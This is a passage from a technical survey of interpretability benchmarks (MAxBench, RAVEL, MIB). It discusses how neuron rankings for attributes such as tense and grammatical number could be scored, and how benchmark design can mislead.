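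The overall score is the harmonic mean of these two scores and two others, for fluency and for following the original prompt. One low score lowers a harmonic mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. An intervention that scores 0.5 on diversity and 2 on the other three gets $4/(0.5+0.5+0.5+2) = 1.14$, while the ordinary average would be 1.63.

The ten methods use directions, flat subspaces, SAE features, Gaussian regions or curves, and none selects single neurons. On Gemma-3-1B, the best subspace method scored 1.59 and a single difference-of-means direction scored 1.04. But points scattered in all directions around the concept's average activation scored 1.39, so the region's location accounted for much of the success. The scattered points did substantially worse on the other models. No method consistently beat a prompt that told the model to mention the concept.

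### Scoring a ranking for a labelled attribute

No existing suite appears to evaluate neuron rankings for labelled attributes such as tense. The suites above all intervene on a model and score its output, so they test which components the model uses. The table lists what each suite evaluates and how researchers could adapt it.

| Suite | What it evaluates | How to enter a neuron ranking |
|---|---|---|
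| RAVEL | Features for one attribute of an entity | Swap the top-$k$ neurons and report Cause and Iso for each $k$ |
| MIB, circuits | An ordering of components or connections for a task | Find a task whose answer depends on the attribute, and rank neurons within components |
| MIB, variables | Features for one variable | Leave the activations in their original coordinates and submit the top-$k$ set as the features |
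| MAxBench | A region for a concept | Move only the top-$k$ neurons toward the sampled values |

A city's continent is the easiest attribute to start with because it has few labels. Researchers could record the activations for each city, rank the neurons with LINEAR, GAUSSIAN and PROBELESS, and swap the activations of each method's top-$k$ neurons between cities. DBM's result would be a useful reference because it shows how well a set of neurons can perform when the method that selects them trains on the swaps. Countries would be harder for GAUSSIAN, which has to estimate a covariance matrix for each country from only a few cities.

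In MAxBench, it is essential to intervene only on the top-$k$ neurons, because moving every neuron toward the concept's average could produce most of the effect regardless of which neurons the ranking placed first.

A benchmark suite for tense would need new data, because the value of RAVEL's "past tense" attribute is each verb's past form, such as "walked", rather than a label that many verbs share. The suite would need pairs of inputs that differ in tense, a model output that reveals the tense, and further prompts to check that the verb and its number stay the same.

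For grammatical number, the closest thing to a shared benchmark is a test of subject-verb agreement created by Marks and colleagues. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. One pair in the test is "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". For each of four sentence types, they selected neurons on 300 pairs and tested them on 40 others. They measured how much of the margin between the two verb forms remained when they set all other neurons to their mean activations, and again when they set only the selected neurons to theirs.

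About 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect results in both directions with RelP, the gradient-based method that Li and Subramani also used. The same test could compare rankings from LINEAR or PROBELESS with RelP's, but it covers only one attribute and very few sentence types.

### How a suite can mislead

Some of MIB's results depend on what counts as a neuron. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. With RelP, circuits of MLP neurons were as small as circuits of SAE features. A low score for "neurons" in one suite may therefore reflect the choice of coordinates rather than a weakness of single units in general.

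Four tasks are also a narrow basis for general conclusions. Mueller and colleagues chose two tasks that researchers had studied extensively and two that were less studied, because repeated work on the same tasks can produce improvements that don't carry over to other tasks. Each of their multiple-choice test sets has 50 questions, so an accuracy of 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Comparing two methods on the same questions reduces this uncertainty, but a lead of a few points would still be weak evidence that one method is better.

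A private test set keeps researchers from fitting their methods to its examples, but they can still fit them to the score. DBM and DAS train on the same kind of swap that the test uses, while LINEAR and PROBELESS never use the model's output. Huang and colleagues show the effect of such training in RAVEL, where adding the Iso condition to DAS's training raised its score by 3.6 points on new entities and 8.3 on new wordings. This is progress if the aim is to control the attribute, but it would be a poor reason to prefer DAS for finding where a model encodes the attribute.

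The track for variables is also limited to tasks whose intermediate steps researchers can write down, and the model may not follow those steps. No original method scored above 44% in any layer for the carried one in Gemma. Either all of them failed to find the variable, or Gemma has no separate variable for the carry where they looked. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about countries and languages, which all five supervised methods had trouble separating. The model may not represent them separately, in which case even an ideal method could not reach a perfect score.

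Designers could avoid such ambiguous results by keeping only tasks on which some method succeeds. This would separate the methods more clearly, but it would favour attributes that models represent neatly and the kinds of unit that already work. It might exclude English grammatical number for multilingual BERT, because that attribute was hard to change whichever ranking was used.
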